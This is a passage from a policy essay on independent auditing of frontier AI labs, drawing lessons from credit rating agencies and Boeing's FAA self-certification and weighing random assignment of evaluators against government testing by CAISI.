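There are only about five frontier labs, so an evaluator that offended one might soon need its cooperation again. If evaluators were assigned to labs at random, as Anthropic suggests, a lab would also have to open its most sensitive systems to people it hadn't chosen, so the government would need to check the evaluators' security as well as their skill.

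#### Credit ratings

Credit ratings show what can happen when companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the companies that issued the securities. An issuer could then ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that offered the highest rating.

The US government officially recognized the main credit rating agencies, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. Recognition didn't keep the ratings accurate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

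Competition doesn't seem to have helped either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that the two older agencies' corporate bond ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. This is evidence against R Street's hope that competition between private regulators would keep them strict.

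In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission didn't adopt it. Random assignment may therefore be hardest to introduce after an auditing industry has developed in which clients choose their auditors.

#### Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration went further than outside auditing and let Boeing's own employees do much of the government's work of certifying the company's aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a sensor gave a false reading.

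The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that the FAA had delegated too much certification work to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's MCAS software. In a 2016 Boeing survey described in the report, 39 percent of the responding employees who did this work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve these employees individually and barred companies from interfering with them.

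The FAA had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) makes a similar case for licensed private regulators of AI, since government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. But it concedes that these regulators might help their clients cheat, and that overseeing them would still take substantial public money.

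Government would save little by delegating because there are only about five frontier labs, and it could end up overseeing as many evaluators as labs. IFP's $84 million estimate for CAISI is less than a twentieth of what the FAA said it would need. That strengthens Khan's case for government-run assessments. Such assessments would remove the auditor's commercial conflict of interest, though after its troubles in 2026 CAISI would also need protection from the White House. Supporters of private regulation would object that a single public tester has no competitor to expose its mistakes.

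According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the independent committees overseeing this work should meet by January 31, 2027. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The government could improve on this without new legislation by asking the companies to let CAISI repeat some of the tests and publish any large differences in the results.

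The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will see more than an annual auditor would, but they will also spend every day among the people they are checking. Paying them from a common fund and moving them between labs would help keep them independent. They are useful because they know a lab's systems, and they would lose some of that familiarity with each move, so they would need to stay at each lab long enough to learn how it works.
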